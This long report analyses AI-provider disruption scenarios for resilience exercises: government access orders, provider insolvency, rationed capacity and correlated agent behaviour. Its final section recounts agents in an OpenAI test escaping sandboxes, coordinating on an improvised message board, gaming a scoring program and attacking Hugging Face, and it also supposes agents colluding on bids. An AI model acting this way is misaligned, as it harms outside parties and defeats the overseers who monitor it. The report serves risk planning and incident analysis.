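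If continuity is the only goal, Europe has a stronger case for building the capacity to run models than for developing the most advanced ones. Data centres under European control, running open-weight models that hospitals and banks had already tested, could have covered an 18-day suspension even if no European company had caught up with Anthropic. Arguments for a European frontier model rest more on defence and economic growth, and an exercise about hospital summaries cannot settle those.

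### Severity settings

Notice matters only in comparison with the time a customer needs to switch. Suppose it needs T days to test and adopt another model, gets N days' notice, and access returns D days after the cut-off. If T is greater than N, the number of days without an approved model is whichever is smaller of

D and T − N

A bank that needs 30 days to switch models would have gone about 18 days without an approved model in June 2026, and would have finished switching about 12 days after Fable 5 came back. If it had been given the 76 days that OpenAI offered Cursor, it would have had no gap. A bank with a tested fallback that it can start in a day would be little affected in either case.

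Organisers should not tell participants the duration, D. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", so in June nobody could work out whether switching was worth the money. A week into the scenario, participants might see a newspaper report that a deal is close and have to choose between paying for a full move and waiting. The organisers can set the actual duration at anything from a week, as with Nayara, to permanent.

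An order can cover one model, all of a provider's models, or certain users, chosen by nationality, ownership or a government list. Rules based on nationality are awkward for employers. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American hospital might have kept Fable 5 for most of its staff and lost it for some of its foreign doctors. A list of approved organisations would divide a sector, because one bank could regain access before another, and a banking supervisor might have to decide whether the first should help the second.

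A mild scenario removes one new model and leaves its predecessor, as happened with Fable 5. The harshest scenario is an order that also covers the alternatives by removing every recent model from one country's providers, which has no precedent. Designers can show the difference by first letting participants switch to their backups, then extending the order to every backup under the same government. Firms that have not recorded which government has jurisdiction over each backup will have to find out during the exercise.

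## Insolvency or market exit of an AI provider

A provider that runs out of money can't keep its servers on for long. Customers usually get more warning of this than of a government order, but it comes through rumours and press reports rather than a dated notice. A solvent provider can also leave the market by closing a product that costs too much to run.

### From a failed funding round to closure

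Many AI developers spend more than they earn and cover the gap by selling shares or borrowing. If investors refuse to provide more money, the provider has to cut spending. It may answer support requests more slowly, postpone new models, or compress its existing ones, which can cause silent degradation. Engineers paid partly in shares have a reason to leave as the shares lose value.

Before a provider files for insolvency, customers can enforce only their contracts. These typically offer credits for outages, a way to export data and a right to leave, but they seldom promise a particular quality of answer. Customers can't demand to see the provider's accounts unless they negotiated that right. A customer that has paid in advance should try to use up its prepaid balance before the filing, because afterward it would be an unsecured creditor, with no claim on any particular asset, and such creditors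 often recover little.

What happens after a filing depends on the procedure:

| | US Chapter 11 | US Chapter 7 (liquidation) | UK administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the company | Usually the existing managers, supervised by a court | A trustee | An administrator, who is a licensed insolvency practitioner |
| Aim | Reorganise the debts or sell the business | Sell the assets and pay creditors | Rescue the company or, failing that, get creditors more than a liquidation would |
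| Does the model keep running? | Usually, while there is money | Usually not, though a court can allow a short period of trading | Only if the administrator can pay for it, often until a quick sale |
| Customer's contract | The company chooses whether to keep it | Ends after 60 days unless the trustee keeps it or the court allows longer | Continues on paper, but the administrator may stop providing the service |

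Chapter 11 gives customers the best chance of continuity. It stops most creditors from seizing assets, and the company can abandon expensive data centre leases while keeping its paying customers. But customers can't force the company to keep providing the service. If it rejects a customer's contract, the customer has a claim for damages, which is normally unsecured. US law lets a software licensee keep using the software after a rejection, in the form it had on the day of the filing, but this is little help to a customer who only rents access to the model.

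Customers can ask for their data back under all three procedures, but someone must still be there to retrieve it. Data protection law still applies to whoever runs the company.

If C is the cash available after the filing, K the daily cost of running the service and R the daily revenue from customers, the service can continue for

C / (K − R) days

A provider with $90 million in cash, costs of $12 million a day and revenue of $9 million a day can keep its service running for 30 days. If departing customers cut revenue by a third, it can do so for only 15. Each customer is right to move early, but each departure shortens the time left for those who haven't moved yet.

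When an AI provider becomes insolvent or leaves the market, eventually either a buyer takes over the service or the servers shut down. A buyer may want only the engineers or the chips, and it can retire the model soon after the sale.

### Builder.ai, May 2025

Builder.ai was a London company that sold an AI-assisted service for building apps. It raised $250 million in May 2023, with Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund among its backers. Its founder stepped down as chief executive in February 2025, according to Sifted. The Stack (2025) reports that the company cut 220 of its 770 staff a month before it collapsed.

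Viola Credit, which had lent Builder.ai $50 million, then seized $37 million from the company's accounts, leaving $5 million, according to the chief executive, as reported in Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025). In a statement quoted by Silicon Canals, Builder.ai said it could not pay that week's wages. The seizure also put it in breach of a plan to pay $88 million in overdue AWS bills. Managers told staff about the insolvency on 20 May, and the company announced it the same day.

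Outsiders would have struggled to see how weak Builder.ai was, because even its lenders had the wrong figures. Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025) cites unnamed sources who said the company had forecast 2024 sales of $220 million and later reported about $50 million.

The announcement did not open a UK administration, and BusinessCloud later found that formal proceedings had still not begun. Former employees therefore lacked the case number they needed to claim the money they were owed. The company was discussing a pre-pack, a sale agreed before an administrator takes office and completed straight afterwards. Until proceedings began, a customer who wanted its data back had no UK administrator to ask.

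Builder.ai promised to meet its obligations over data and intellectual property. Press coverage focused on the lenders and staff, so it is unclear when customers' apps stopped working or how many customers recovered their code. The collapse is a limited precedent for the failure of a model provider, because customers can in principle take an app's code to another developer, which they can't do with a closed model. Its speed is more instructive, since a customer that started looking for a replacement when the job cuts became public had about a month to find one.

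### The end of Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, its video generator. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora used a lot of computing power and that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on fewer products. The app closed on 26 April, 33 days after the announcement. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the closing date for the API, which gave businesses 184 days from the announcement. The first announcement contained no dates, so they had somewhat less time to plan around a known deadline.

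Users could export their videos, and OpenAI said it would permanently delete what remained after the deadlines. According to The Decoder, it had not decided whether to offer a last chance to export after that. An administrator with 15 days of cash can't afford to run an unwanted service for six months, as a solvent company can, whatever notice the contract requires.

### Could the largest providers fail?

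The finances of OpenAI and Anthropic differ considerably, and so does the quality of the evidence. Anthropic published a prospectus before it listed its shares in November 2026. Auditors check the annual figures in a prospectus, but normally not the half-year or quarterly ones. OpenAI is still private, and most of its figures come from press reports based on unnamed sources.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
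|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96bn | About $10bn |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $567m | About $13.5bn |
| Funds at the end of September 2026 | $146.6bn, including unused bank credit | Over $100bn |
| Basis | Mainly company disclosures; quarter unaudited | Press reports; cash figure unverified |

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Most of its $80.7 billion loss in the latter period came from accounting charges that arose because the company had become more valuable, and its operating loss was $693 million. Investors then bought $81.3 billion of its shares in a sale that CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes as a record. Israel National News' *From record IPO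 to market surge* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and three chip companies were among those who invested another $26 billion.

Anthropic's amended prospectus lists $900.9 billion in compute commitments, the figure reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due within 12 months and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. Revenue at the third-quarter pace would be about $68 billion a year, so Anthropic must keep growing, raise more money or renegotiate. About 80% of an earlier, smaller total was payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*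 that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time. Five of them provide about a quarter of its revenue.

OpenAI reportedly expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. The figures come from unnamed sources cited by The Information, and Dina (2026) notes in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* that they are unverified. OpenAI was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, and it has no rating from the main credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

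Even so, OpenAI is not close to running out of money. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI Faces Financial Difficulties* (2026), also relying on The Information, reports that the company has more than $100 billion in cash. At $45 billion a year, that would last over two years without new funding. The weak point is the forecast that revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027. If revenue were 20% lower and costs stayed the same, OpenAI would use $61 billion that year, and at that rate $100 billion would last about 20 months.

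On these figures, neither company is likely to become insolvent in 2027. Failure by 2030 is harder to rule out, because both depend on growth that nobody can verify in advance. If one did fail, there would be good reasons to keep its models running. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was almost twice its $8.9 billion of computing and infrastructure expenses, so a buyer who got out of some of the company's long-term commitments might have a profitable business.

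### How debt ties the companies together

AI companies and their suppliers increasingly pay for data centres with borrowed money. The European Central Bank's November 2026 *Financial Stability Review* warns that this financing is opaque because the companies own parts of one another and have promised to buy one another's products. Such circular financing makes it hard to tell how much demand is real. Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* reports that, according to the review, large technology companies had commitments of over $4 trillion outside their balance sheets in mid-2026, and their debts often last longer than the useful life of the chips they pay for.

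One of Anthropic's deals shows how an AI provider's default could cause losses for both its supplier and the lenders. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy $63 billion of equipment from the chipmaker Broadcom and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the gap between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). If $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. The sale price might well be low, since these chips suit fewer users than Nvidia's. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, says such guarantees may make individual lenders safer while concentrating risk in the financial system as a whole.

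If lenders stop financing data centres, a hospital would be affected through its AI provider, which would get less capacity or pay more for it, perhaps when its own investors are also becoming cautious. Investors can change their minds quickly. In October 2026 some cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026).

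### Exit plans for a model nobody can copy

Financial supervisors already require firms to plan for losing a supplier. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, sets out its expectations in supervisory statement SS2/21. A firm should have a tested business continuity plan and a documented exit plan for each important outsourcing contract. The exit plan has to cover both a planned exit for commercial or strategic reasons and a stressed exit, such as one forced by the supplier's insolvency.

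The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions. Firms must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house. Their contracts must include a transition period during which the supplier continues the service. The contracts must also provide for the return of data if the supplier becomes insolvent, and firms must consider which country's insolvency law would apply.

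These rules suit a database better than a closed model. A bank can move its data, prompts, logs and test set, but not the model. Neither another supplier nor the bank's own staff can take over the same service, so the bank has to switch to a different model that makes different mistakes. A bank also most needs the transition period when its provider fails, but an insolvent provider may not have the money to honour it.

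A usable exit plan therefore names a replacement, gives the date when staff last tested it on real work and records how the results differed. In a planned exit, a bank has time to run the replacement alongside the current system, but in a stressed exit it needs the replacement ready or must be able to do the work by hand. A plan that only lists three other providers might pass a quick review, but the bank would still need weeks of testing before it could switch.

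Both sets of rules put these duties on the financial firm. The UK also has a Critical Third Party regime, which lets regulators oversee suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical. Its rules require those suppliers to prepare for an orderly end to their services. In July 2026 the Bank of England was still stressing the importance of putting the regime into operation. None of the three sets of rules covers hospitals or town halls, so similar duties apply there only if their own regulators impose them.

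### Putting the weights in escrow

In software escrow, a supplier deposits its code with a neutral agent, who releases it to customers after an agreed event such as insolvency. SS2/21 mentions escrow as a possible temporary measure for keeping a service running. An AI provider could deposit a model's weights, along with the tokenizer, the settings, the safety filters and the software that runs the model. It would have to update the deposit with every new version. Customers would also need a licence to run the model themselves.

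Providers have strong reasons to refuse. The weights are among their most valuable property, a thief needs to copy them only once, and lenders may have a claim on them.

Even a complete escrow deposit of the model is useless without the computing capacity to run it. A sector that makes 2 million decisions a day, with 600 tokens of output for each, would need an average of about 13,900 tokens a second, and perhaps three times as many at the busiest hour. If a group of 16 chips running one copy of the model can write 2,000 tokens a second, the sector would need 21 groups, or 336 chips, to handle that peak. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, they would cost about $24,000 a day, which a banking sector could easily afford. But nobody can count on finding 336 free chips in the week a major provider fails, so someone would have to reserve them in advance.

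The sector would also need engineers who know how to run the provider's model, and those who know it best would be looking for new jobs. An escrow agreement could include retention payments for a small team and a yearly test of whether the escrow agent can start the model using only what was deposited. A cloud company that already hosts the model might be a better holder than a traditional escrow agent, since it has the chips and some of the staff. But it could also be one of the provider's largest creditors and have its own reasons to switch the model off. For most hospitals, an open-weight model on shared hardware is a more realistic backup.

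### Severity settings

What participants do with the warning matters more than how many weeks of it they get. Organisers can start with a senior engineer's resignation, then a report of a failed funding round two weeks later, then slower support, and finally an insolvency filing. They should record when each firm decides to move. If the filing comes in week 6, the service stops two weeks later and a move takes 30 days, a firm must start before the end of week 4, when it has only press reports to justify the cost. Some exercises should end with the provider finding new investors, so that participants don't learn to leave a provider at every rumour.

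The scenario is milder if the provider finds a buyer, but customers can still be harmed. The buyer might keep the model for only 90 days, double the price, or be a company with which some customers can't do business. Scenario designers can leave the sale uncertain for two weeks and have the administrator ask customers to pay in advance to keep the servers running. Each firm then has to decide whether to pay, knowing that the service may close anyway if the others refuse.

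The most severe scenario is for several providers to fail together. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025). A loss at a shared investor or chip supplier could therefore hurt both companies at once, as could a general refusal to lend. But one provider's failure could also help its rivals by sending them its customers, so a scenario of joint failure needs a shared cause that its designer can name.

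If the failed providers handled a share m of the sector's work, the survivors' workload rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − m)

If a provider with 20% of the work drops out, the others must take on 25% more to replace it. If two providers with 60% between them fail, the remaining ones would need two and a half times their usual capacity, when lenders may be refusing to finance more.

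## Rationed capacity and partial service

When a large provider fails, its rivals keep running, but they may not have enough chips for everyone who switches to them. The result is a brownout, in which the service is slow, rationed or intermittent but has not stopped. A brownout can also start when demand outgrows a provider's own servers. On 21 January 2026, some users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got errors and slow replies for almost an hour and a half because Anthropic had not allocated enough computing capacity to the model, according to the company's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026).

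Complaints suggest that such days are becoming more common. The internet-measurement firm Ookla counted the days on which trouble reports about an AI app exceeded ten times the app's daily median. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* gives six such days across four apps in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the same quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. A fast-growing service passes that threshold more easily, so the figures may exaggerate the trend. But ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that Claude's disruption clustered around surges in demand and new model releases, as well as general instability.

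### What customers can see

| What the provider does | What the customer notices |
|---|---|
| Makes requests wait in a queue | Slower answers, usually without an explanation |
| Limits usage | A refusal, often with the error code 429 ("too many requests"), or a used-up allowance |
| Serves some customers first | The others wait longer or get more refusals, but can't see who went ahead of them |
| Shortens answers or reasoning | Shorter text is visible; less reasoning often isn't |
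| Substitutes a smaller model | Nothing except worse answers, unless the provider announces it |

A hospital can find the first three in its own logs. The last two can cause silent degradation. Some substitution is done openly, as when ChatGPT switches paying customers to Luna after they use up their allowance.

### Limits and paid priority in 2026

Claude plans limit how much a customer can do in each five-hour session, and in late March 2026 Anthropic made that allowance run out faster at busy times, on weekdays between 5am and 11am Pacific time. The change applied to the free, Pro and Max plans and did not affect weekly limits, PiunikaWeb (2026) reports. An Anthropic employee, Thariq Shihipar, explained the change in posts on X after days of complaints. He expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during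 peak hours* points out that the busy period fell in the afternoon and early evening in Britain. An office there that relied on these plans would have run short during working hours.

The restriction lasted at least a month. In May Anthropic rented all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. It then announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it was ending the peak-hours reduction for Pro and Max users of Claude Code, doubling the tool's five-hour limits and raising the limits for businesses that call its Opus models directly.

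OpenAI's customers ran into limits too. On 16 June, users of its programming tool Codex saw the message "Selected Model is at Capacity" for about 3.3 hours, according to IsDown's *Codex "Selected Model is at Capacity" Error* (2026). Earlier, on 6 March, a fault used up Codex users' allowances too quickly, so some hit their limit early even though it had not changed (IsDown, *Issues with Increased Codex Usage Rate*, 2026).

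Businesses can pay OpenAI for faster handling, called Priority Processing. According to an OpenAI incident report (2026), a faulty configuration overloaded systems that several services shared on the night of 2 June. Priority requests slowed down along with ordinary ones because the delay arose before the requests reached the model.

This kind of priority goes to customers who pay for it, regardless of how essential their work is. Large customers' contracts are private, so it is unclear whether any hospital or bank has priority because of the service it provides. Older networks have public schemes that give priority to essential services. In the United States, the Wireless Priority Service moves registered emergency and government users ahead of others when mobile networks are congested. Britain's plan for a severe electricity shortage disconnects areas in turn and exempts protected sites,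 such as major hospitals.

Both schemes identify the user or the site in advance, which is harder with AI. A hospital may use the same account for urgent patient summaries and newsletter drafts, and a provider that sells through a software vendor may not know that the end user is a hospital. Customers would have to label their own requests, and every customer would be tempted to label everything urgent. A provider could discourage this by capping each customer's urgent requests.

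### Why delay rises so steeply

In the simplest queueing model, a single server handles μ requests a minute on average, and λ requests a minute arrive at random. The mean time a request spends in the system, including its wait, is

1 / (μ − λ)

Suppose the server can handle 30 requests a minute. At 80% utilisation, 24 requests arrive each minute and the mean response time is 10 seconds. At 95%, 28.5 arrive and the mean response time is 40 seconds. An increase in demand of less than a fifth has therefore quadrupled the response time. A provider with thousands of servers can spread requests among them, so its delays stay low until utilisation is higher, then rise more abruptly.

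Software rarely waits forever. If a hospital's program gives up after 30 seconds, this model implies that it abandons about 5% of requests at 80% utilisation and 47% at 95%. Most programs then try again. If half of all requests fail and the program retries each one up to three times, the traffic for every original request is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 1.875

A server that was 95% busy now receives requests for 178% of its capacity. More requests fail, which causes still more retries, and the server may waste time finishing answers that nobody is waiting for anymore.

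Pandey and Singh (2026) ran into this problem in *ContinuityBench* while testing software that switches conversations from a failed provider to a backup. They moved 100 conversations at once to a Google Gemini account limited to 15 requests a minute. Each refused request was retried after exactly two seconds, so the retries arrived together, at a rate of up to 3,000 a minute. The backup never recovered, and the switching software eventually crashed.

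Pandey and Singh's remedy was exponential backoff with jitter. The wait roughly doubles after each refusal, up to 30 seconds, and includes a random fraction of a second to spread out the retries. Pandey and Singh, who work for a company that sells such software, report that this ended the crashes, but their successful final runs used Claude as the backup because Gemini's limit was too strict for the test. Backoff also doesn't add capacity, so at a limit of 15 requests a minute, 100 requests still take almost seven minutes. The catalogue *FailureAtlas* (2026) lists the same failure and adds that retries can lead to charges for partly completed answers, though its evidence comes from the same tests.

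### When one provider's customers move to another

Suppose three equal providers each run at 75% of capacity. One fails, and its customers divide evenly between the other two. Demand on each remaining provider rises by 37.5 percentage points to 112.5% of its capacity, so it must turn away at least one request in nine. If customers retry each refusal up to three times, traffic settles at about 237% of capacity, and one in nine of the original requests still goes unanswered.

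If one of n equal providers fails, the others can take on all its work only if each normally runs at no more than (n − 1)/n of its capacity, which is 67% for three providers. Serving the same demand at 67% instead of 75% takes 12.5% more chips. The extra chips would sit idle most of the time, and no single provider has much reason to buy them for its rivals' customers. In practice, some customers will wait for their usual provider to return. With three providers at 75%, the other two stay within capacity if no more than two-thirds of the displaced work moves to them, although they would be very slow at nearly 100%.

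The best test so far came on 3 September 2026, when three major services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes. The times below are in New York time and come from Ticong (2026), *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, and Tauschek (2026), *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*.

| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
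|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9:26am | 12:16pm | Infrastructure issues |
| Grok | 9:30am | 1:07pm | Outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 10:43am | 12:55pm | A routing error |

Gemini may have been a fourth. Outside monitoring showed failures between about 10:45 and 11:15, but Google listed no incident.

Claude and Grok failed within minutes of each other, and a shared cause explains this better than customers moving from one to the other. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners", and Anthropic, which runs Claude, is one of its tenants in Memphis. But Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) says it is unclear which partners the company meant. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) lists Anthropic as the data centre's only user, so Grok presumably runs elsewhere. If so, the two services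 would need something else in common, such as a power supply or a network link.

On 14 July, a routing change sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of its capacity and overloaded that part for 40 minutes, according to OpenAI (2026). ChatGPT's trouble began 77 minutes after Claude's, so Claude's customers could have contributed to it, as some users on X suggested, ITPro reports. Mathrubhumi (2026) found no verified evidence that they did, and the routing change is enough to explain the overload.

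In other incidents, customers switched services without bringing down the one they moved to. On 23 February 2026, 6% of requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 in GitHub Copilot failed, and automatic notices directed users to other models. The other models had no problems, according to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2026). The closest thing to spillover is an outage that Anthropic blamed on "unprecedented demand" while many ChatGPT users were trying Claude. These users were not leaving because ChatGPT had failed, and the outage mostly did not affect business customers' direct connections (Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'*).

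Nobody has yet shown one AI provider's outage overloading another. The risk is still credible because it requires only high utilisation and automatic switching between providers, which more firms now set up. Some overlapping outages have a simpler explanation, such as a fault at a supplier the providers share. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for many companies, took ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity offline together, according to tianpan.co's *The Model API Is Tier 0 Now*.

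### Detecting a brownout

An average delay can look acceptable while some users wait far too long. If nine requests in ten take two seconds and the tenth takes a minute, the mean is 7.8 seconds and the median is two seconds. The 95th percentile, the delay that 95% of requests do not exceed, is a minute. A firm should track the 95th percentile separately for each model and each hour of the day.

Customers need their own measurements because a provider's published figures combine all customers. OpenAI's *Users may experience elevated error rate in Codex* (2026) includes a standing caveat that its availability figures combine all tiers and models, and that an individual customer's experience may differ. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot AI Model Providers* (2026) reports that failures for Claude Fable 5 in Copilot peaked at 21% on 29 July 2026, while the average across all requests was 0.006%.

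Refusal codes are useful but can mislead. In the June incident at OpenAI, Codex users got 429 codes although they had not exceeded any limit, because the system that checks limits was not working properly. GitLab, a platform for software developers that uses shared capacity on Google's Vertex AI, has the opposite problem. When Google's servers refuse a request with a 429, GitLab's software reports it to customers as a general server error. Users may also get no warning at all, as in February 2026, when GitHub set the limits for one model too low for actual demand and a misconfiguration blocked the message that should have told them (GitHub, 2026).

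To check for substitution, a firm can record the model name returned with each answer, though that is only the provider's label. A better check is to run the same test set at busy and quiet hours. If scores fall every weekday afternoon and recover at night, rationing is a likely cause.

### Remedies and their costs

A firm can reserve capacity with its main provider or a backup, but it pays for that capacity whether or not it uses it. Suppose a reservation costs £2,000 a day and the firm needs it on three days a year. The annual bill is £730,000, or about £243,000 for each day of use. That may be a good price for protecting a bank's fraud checks but far too much for its meeting notes. GitLab's engineers faced this choice on a small scale when they asked whether to accept more errors or pay for guaranteed capacity on Vertex AI. Reservations also leave less capacity for customers who can't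 afford them, unless the provider buys more chips.

Shedding less important work does less harm. A surviving provider facing demand at 112.5% of its capacity would return to 80% if its customers dropped or postponed 29% of their requests. Reports and routine summaries can often wait a few hours. Managers must choose this work in advance, and engineers must build a way to switch it off. Without that switch, according to the tianpan.co essay, the whole workload moves to the backup and overwhelms it.

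A firm can also fall back on a smaller model that runs on its own computers. Notebookcheck (2026) considers such models more valuable in an outage than a second subscription, despite their lower quality. It mentions Meta's Muse Glimmer, which needs a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. One such card can help a single office but not a whole hospital.

Firms need to rehearse any of these remedies at full load. Pandey and Singh's software passed conversations to a backup almost perfectly when it handled five at once. With 100, a programming error mixed fragments of different people's conversations together, and only about 28% reached the backup intact. In a hospital, the same error would put one patient's details into another's summary.

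### Severity settings

The designer first sets the fraction of demand that the provider can serve. Incidents at individual models suggest a fairly high fraction. Failures peaked at about 14% for one OpenAI model in Copilot in January 2026, according to GitHub (2026), and an Anthropic outage pushed GitLab's AI error rate to 17.66% in September 2025 (GitLab's *Error rate SLO violation for anthropic model inferences in ai-gateway* (2025)). Serving only 60% of demand is a much harsher scenario and needs a cause that participants will believe, such as the loss of a large data centre.

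Most of these incidents lasted between half an hour and four hours, but Anthropic's peak-hours limits lasted for weeks. Duration matters because postponed work piles up. If a provider serves a fraction s of demand for D days, and afterwards has spare capacity equal to a fraction r of normal demand, clearing the backlog takes

(1 − s) × D / r days

If customers get 60% of the AI capacity they normally use for five days, they postpone two days' work. If they then have 25% more capacity than they normally use, they need another eight days to catch up, so the disruption lasts 13 days.

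Who loses service depends on the provider's priority rule. Suppose the provider can serve 60% of demand and essential services account for 20% of that demand. If it refuses requests at random, hospitals lose 40% of theirs. If essential services go first, they lose nothing and everybody else gets half of what they need. If customers who pay for priority go first and make up 60% of demand, a hospital that hasn't paid gets nothing. Organisers can withhold the rule at the start and let participants discover, by comparing their refusals, that some are served and others are not.

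## Correlated misbehaviour of many deployed agents

The conversations that overloaded the backup account in Pandey and Singh's test all did the same thing at the same moment, although they had no contact with one another, because they followed the same rule and received the same refusal. Agents could do far more damage this way, because they can move money, place orders or delete files, and thousands of them may run on one model.

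### Common response and coordination

A common response occurs when copies of a model, or similar models, react alike to the same signal without communicating. Agents coordinate when they exchange information and use it to act together.

Large payments between banks are an example of common response. Many central banks run systems that settle each payment separately and in full, using money that banks hold at the central bank. A bank needs less cash if it waits for incoming payments before sending its own. *From prompts to payments* describes a simulated agent that managed cash this way and passed unusual or possibly fraudulent instructions to a person. That is good behaviour for one bank, but if the agents of twenty banks all decide at 10am to wait for incoming money, each waits for the others and payments between them stop.

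Savings could move in the same way. Chia Der Jiun, who runs Singapore's financial regulator, said that customers' agents could make money move faster "for smaller differences in benefits and incentives" (Tan, 2026, *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*). Suppose that 500,000 customers of a bank have agents that look for the best interest rate, and a rival raises its rate by a tenth of a percentage point. If the agents move an average of £4,000 each, the bank loses £2 billion of deposits in an afternoon, even though the average customer gains only £4 a year.

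AI agents might coordinate in procurement. Suppliers' agents could, for example, bid for hospitals' orders of surgical gloves through one online portal, where they can also exchange messages about delivery dates. If five suppliers used such agents, the agents could use the messages to take turns submitting the lowest bid. Each bid would look like an ordinary price, and the hospitals would pay too much. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that trading agents could collude too.

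Closing the portal's message channel would probably hinder the glove suppliers' agents, but no similar measure would help the waiting banks. Investigators also have less evidence after a common response, because it leaves no messages, only similar actions at similar times.

Agents can also influence one another through prices. In October 2016 sterling fell by about 9% within minutes, during thin overnight trading, and then partly recovered. The official investigation, summarised in the commentary *Agents of Change, Indeed*, found no single cause. One contributor was a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level. Each sale lowered the price, which triggered more orders. Stop-loss orders are simple automatic rules, so a crash of this kind can happen without AI.

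### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The clearest real case of coordination happened at OpenAI, during tests of how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The company ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the coordination back to May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach and left a note on a shared internal service asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and they came to use the service as a message board.

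On 8 July agents got onto the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, where they had inferred they might find material about their tests.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated the agents' behaviour. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on any of the test's tasks, and they spent the following days trying to make the scoring program accept it. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out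 how the scoring program worked.

That leaves about 500 agents that used the board but did not join the attack. One of them called the attack malicious and took no part in it, according to a passage quoted by a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of the report posted on the forum LessWrong. Even agents with similar tasks and a shared message board did not all behave alike.

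OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an evaluation, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic brought down the shared service. Responders took it offline the next day, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. But the incident managers did not realise that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents had built a new board.

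OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out that its own agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI started containment on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and 55 days after the internal team's sighting in May.

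The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July. The account of the missed warnings therefore depends on the company's own report.

### From a test environment to a bank

The incident is limited evidence about the agents that banks and hospitals use. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its customers' models have, and the tests rewarded breaking into systems. The model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The company believes its production guardrails would have flagged the activity as unsafe, though it is judging its own product. An agent that pays a bank's invoices also has different tools and instructions. The proportion of 700 in 1,200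 therefore cannot be used to estimate how many of a bank's agents would join an attack.

The incident's origins are more relevant to ordinary firms. The agent that left the note needed a protein database for its task and was not trying to hack anything. A few days earlier, another agent had tried to get past the network controls because it could not open the files for a spreadsheet. Ordinary firms also give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, and their agents may share services and passwords. A bank's staff could easily make OpenAI's mistake of treating each alert as a separate technical fault.

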